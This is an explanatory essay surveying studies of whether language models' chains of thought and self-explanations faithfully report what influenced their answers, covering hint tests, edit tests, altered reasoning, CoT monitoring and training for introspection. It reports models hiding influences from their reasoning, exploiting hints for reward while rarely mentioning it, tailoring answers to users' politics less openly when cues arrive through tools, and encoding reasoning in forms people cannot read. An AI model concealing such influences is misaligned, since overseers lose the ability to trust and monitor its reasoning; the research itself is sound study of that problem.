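The most common test checks whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. Suppose a model answers C to a law question. A researcher adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the model switches to A, but its reasoning cites only legal principles. Unless the switch was random variation between runs, the professor's opinion changed the answer and the reasoning left it out.

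Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answers but never appeared in the reasoning.

Researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models probably did not omit it for lack of space. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved these rates a little, then stopped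 helping. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning relied on the hint. By this measure, the models disclosed the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as "professor believes", then used three other models to judge only the texts without a match. It gave a rate of 82.6%.

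| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

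When the hint was a professor's opinion, the disclosure rate depended heavily on what counted as disclosure. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor or otherwise passed the second method, but Claude classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. By Claude's classification, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost double the figure from Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the two studies don't show that models have become more faithful.

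Users often see only the final answer, not the chain of thought, so they can miss most signs of the hint. A rough keyword search found such signs in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to explain it.

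Newer models also omit influences that reach them in less obvious ways. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model learns about the user's politics from either the user's message or a tool result, such as a search of the user's email, and then discusses a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. When the information came from a tool, all 15 models produced fewer chains of thought that stated an intention to tailor the answer, among answers that matched the user's preference. The gaps ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close them.

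These gaps are harder to interpret than those in Young's study. Only 43% to 58% of the answers that took a stance matched the user's preference, and each topic had two sides, so some answers may have matched by chance, leaving the model with no influence to disclose. If information from tools influences models less, more of the matches would be coincidences, and the rate of disclosure would fall even if the models disclosed every influence.

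A hint test can show that an explanation is incomplete, but it cannot show that the rest of the explanation is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it. The reasoning is then part of the cause of the answer, as in the example of the argument for A. But someone who asks why the model chose A rather than C still needs to know about the professor. Passing the hint test also proves little, because the test covers only the influence that the researcher planted.

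### Changing a word

Edit tests examine ordinary parts of the input instead of hints. In Cheah and colleagues' example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to say whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. The model chooses "to be helpful", but when the researcher inserts "secretly" before "stayed", it chooses "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. If the inserted word had made no difference, the explanation should not cite it.

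The score is the correlation between whether inserted words changed the answer and whether the explanations mentioned them. Suppose a researcher tries 100 insertions and 50 change the answer. If the explanations mention 40 of those 50 words and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentioned every inserted word would score zero but would pass a test that counted only omissions.

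The test shows whether explanations track the words that change answers, but not whether they describe those words' role correctly. It can also penalise a true explanation. If "secretly" lowered the probability of "to be helpful" from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer would stay the same, so the test would count any mention of the word as an error.

Researchers can also ask a model to predict the effect of an edit. For example, a researcher could ask a model to rewrite a negative review so that the model would label it positive, then give it the new review in a separate conversation to see whether it does. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this general kind and found that the results depended heavily on the model and dataset.

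Even strong recent models fail some simple tests of whether they can predict their own answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a school-level maths problem. GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so in all ten. When asked separately, both models predicted that their answer would stay the same. A model whose answers seldom change can score well by always predicting no change, so Zeng and colleagues measure how much a model's predictions improve on a simple guess of this kind.

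Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because fewer models fall for the hints. Their own test is a forward simulation: a second model sees the original question and answer and predicts the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The score is

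(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Each question, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would leave, had a similar version that differed in at most two details. The score is the share of error that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. The 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11% and 37%.

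The explanations were sometimes badly wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. For 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations, all five models making predictions were wrong.

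To test whether self-knowledge caused the gains, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. In every family, another model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of those explanations may have been accurate because the models weigh the same facts in similar ways. Only the small additional gain from a model's own explanations could be evidence of self-knowledge.

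### Altering the written reasoning

A third test changes the chain of thought. Suppose a model has to calculate 7 + 8 × 2 and writes that 8 × 2 is 16. A researcher changes the 16 to 18 and lets the model continue. If it answers 25, the answer depends on the written step. If it still answers 23, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have used the text and corrected the mistake.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. The models' answers depended on this reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which tried to replicate one of their results in other models, recounts that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger ones. As the title suggests, a model may depend less on its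 written reasoning partly because it can solve the problem without it.

A change in the answer is good evidence of causal faithfulness, but it does not show that the model uses the words as a reader would understand them. Young cites work in which models encoded reasoning steps in text in a form people could not recognise. A change in the answer also would not reveal an unmentioned hint that had shaped the argument from the start. The test cannot be used on a justification written after the answer, because that text cannot affect the answer.

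### When the model needs to write

The dependence on difficulty is also a reason to trust some chains of thought. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a report. A model that can use a hint immediately can do so without writing about it. If using the hint requires several steps of working, the model will probably write those steps in the chain of thought.

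METR tested this on three models, including Claude Opus 4. It chose maths problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten and asked for numerical rather than multiple-choice answers, which made guessing hard. It then added clues of varying difficulty. One was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and an instruction to add 4 to the puzzle's solution. If a model then answered the original problem correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

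METR found only three plausible failures of faithfulness in 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to understand the clue. This count uses a relaxed definition, under which a chain of thought can be faithful if it shows every major step, even if it never mentions the clue. In one invented example, the model multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and attributes the calculation to a dream. A reader can follow the arithmetic, but the model's statement about where it came from is false. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with difficult clues.

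The steps a model writes out may be enough for monitoring. METR gave another model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the answer had come from a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and cleared 96.2% of the others. But at those rates, if only one run in 1,000 used a forbidden clue, the monitor would raise about 38 false alarms for each such run it caught. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

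This is a good argument for reading the chain of thought when a model plans something complicated. It gives much less support to explanations of sentiment labels, which models can often produce in a single word without any reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a compatible position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recommending that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring but verify them before treating them as explanations.

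### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training does not reward accurate self-explanations, developers could add a reward for them. Cheah and colleagues based such a reward on the edit test. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and asked the model to explain its answer after giving it. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

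For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The results for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer, are less clear. The paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but gives the same figures for a different kind of training, so at least one pair is probably an error. It also gives its best score on new datasets, 0.691, for both kinds of training.

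The other kind of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They learned to do this, but in their explanations they often still wrote that the inserted word had not affected them. Learning to detect an influence was therefore not enough to make the models report it.

Cheah and colleagues found that the reward-based training carried over well to new datasets but poorly to new kinds of edit. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.178 on inserted opinions. Qwen showed no transfer from words to opinions, and neither model showed transfer from opinions to words. Another weakness is that the researchers recorded, before training began, which insertions mattered. If training changed the model's decisions, the model might have been learning to explain its earlier decisions instead of its current ones.

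Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if someone removed a hint, using correct explanations of its behaviour before training. The training objective was

error in the explanations + λ · change in the model's answers

where λ sets how strongly training discourages the model from changing its answers. Some answers changed anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. The training data still contains the old explanation, that removing the hint changes A to B. When old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on hinted exam questions, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% on refusals of requests. With λ at zero, the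 explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

The model's explanations also covered behaviour it had only just learned. Guo and colleagues trained it to answer questions about invented, meaningless subjects, without giving it any explanations of those answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new questions of the same kind.

Unlike most tests of self-explanations, this study also changed the model's internal numbers. Guo and colleagues copied numbers the model computed for one question into its processing of another, then measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. Across different places in the network, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because the model has to process the same question for both tasks, and the version trained with λ at zero had a correlation of 0.53. The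 increase is still some of the best evidence that a self-explanation can draw on the computation behind an answer. But the explanations only predicted the effect of one known cue, and the researchers trained each model on a single task.

Zeng and colleagues trained models on a wider range of questions, taken from about 100 datasets. Models from three open families became better at predicting their own behaviour, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks they had not been trained on. However, Zeng and colleagues concluded from experiments across models that the gains were not clear evidence of introspection. A model can get better at predicting itself by learning how language models usually respond to edits, without any special access to its own computation.

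### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A model could translate a technical explanation into plain language, or give a doctor evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor decide. Several models could also argue for different views. Researchers would then measure whether people made more accurate decisions, worked faster or overruled the model at the right times.

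The strongest part of this case is that people can evaluate an argument without knowing where it came from. If a model's explanation includes the claim that a patient's symptoms fit a second diagnosis, the doctor can check that claim against the patient's records, whether or not it influenced the model's answer.

Even if the explanation improved decisions, that would not show it was faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrated with random heat maps. Sun (2026) likewise argues that usefulness and plausibility are not enough without faithfulness, in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Herrewijnen and colleagues largely agree, presenting actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. They write that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for the doctor, who can check the argument independently,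 but right for anyone who wants to repair or challenge the model's decision.

There is also little sign that more faithful explanations are more useful, at least to other models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* put models' own explanations into prompts as worked examples. Choosing the ones that scored highest for faithfulness improved accuracy only slightly on average, and sometimes reduced it. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people.

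Which standard matters depends on how someone intends to use the explanation. A restaurant owner who wants ideas for better service can benefit from a model's comments on a review even if those comments had no part in the rating. But an owner who wants to appeal the rating needs to know what produced it, and a comment about slow waiters would not help if the model had actually responded to the restaurant's name.
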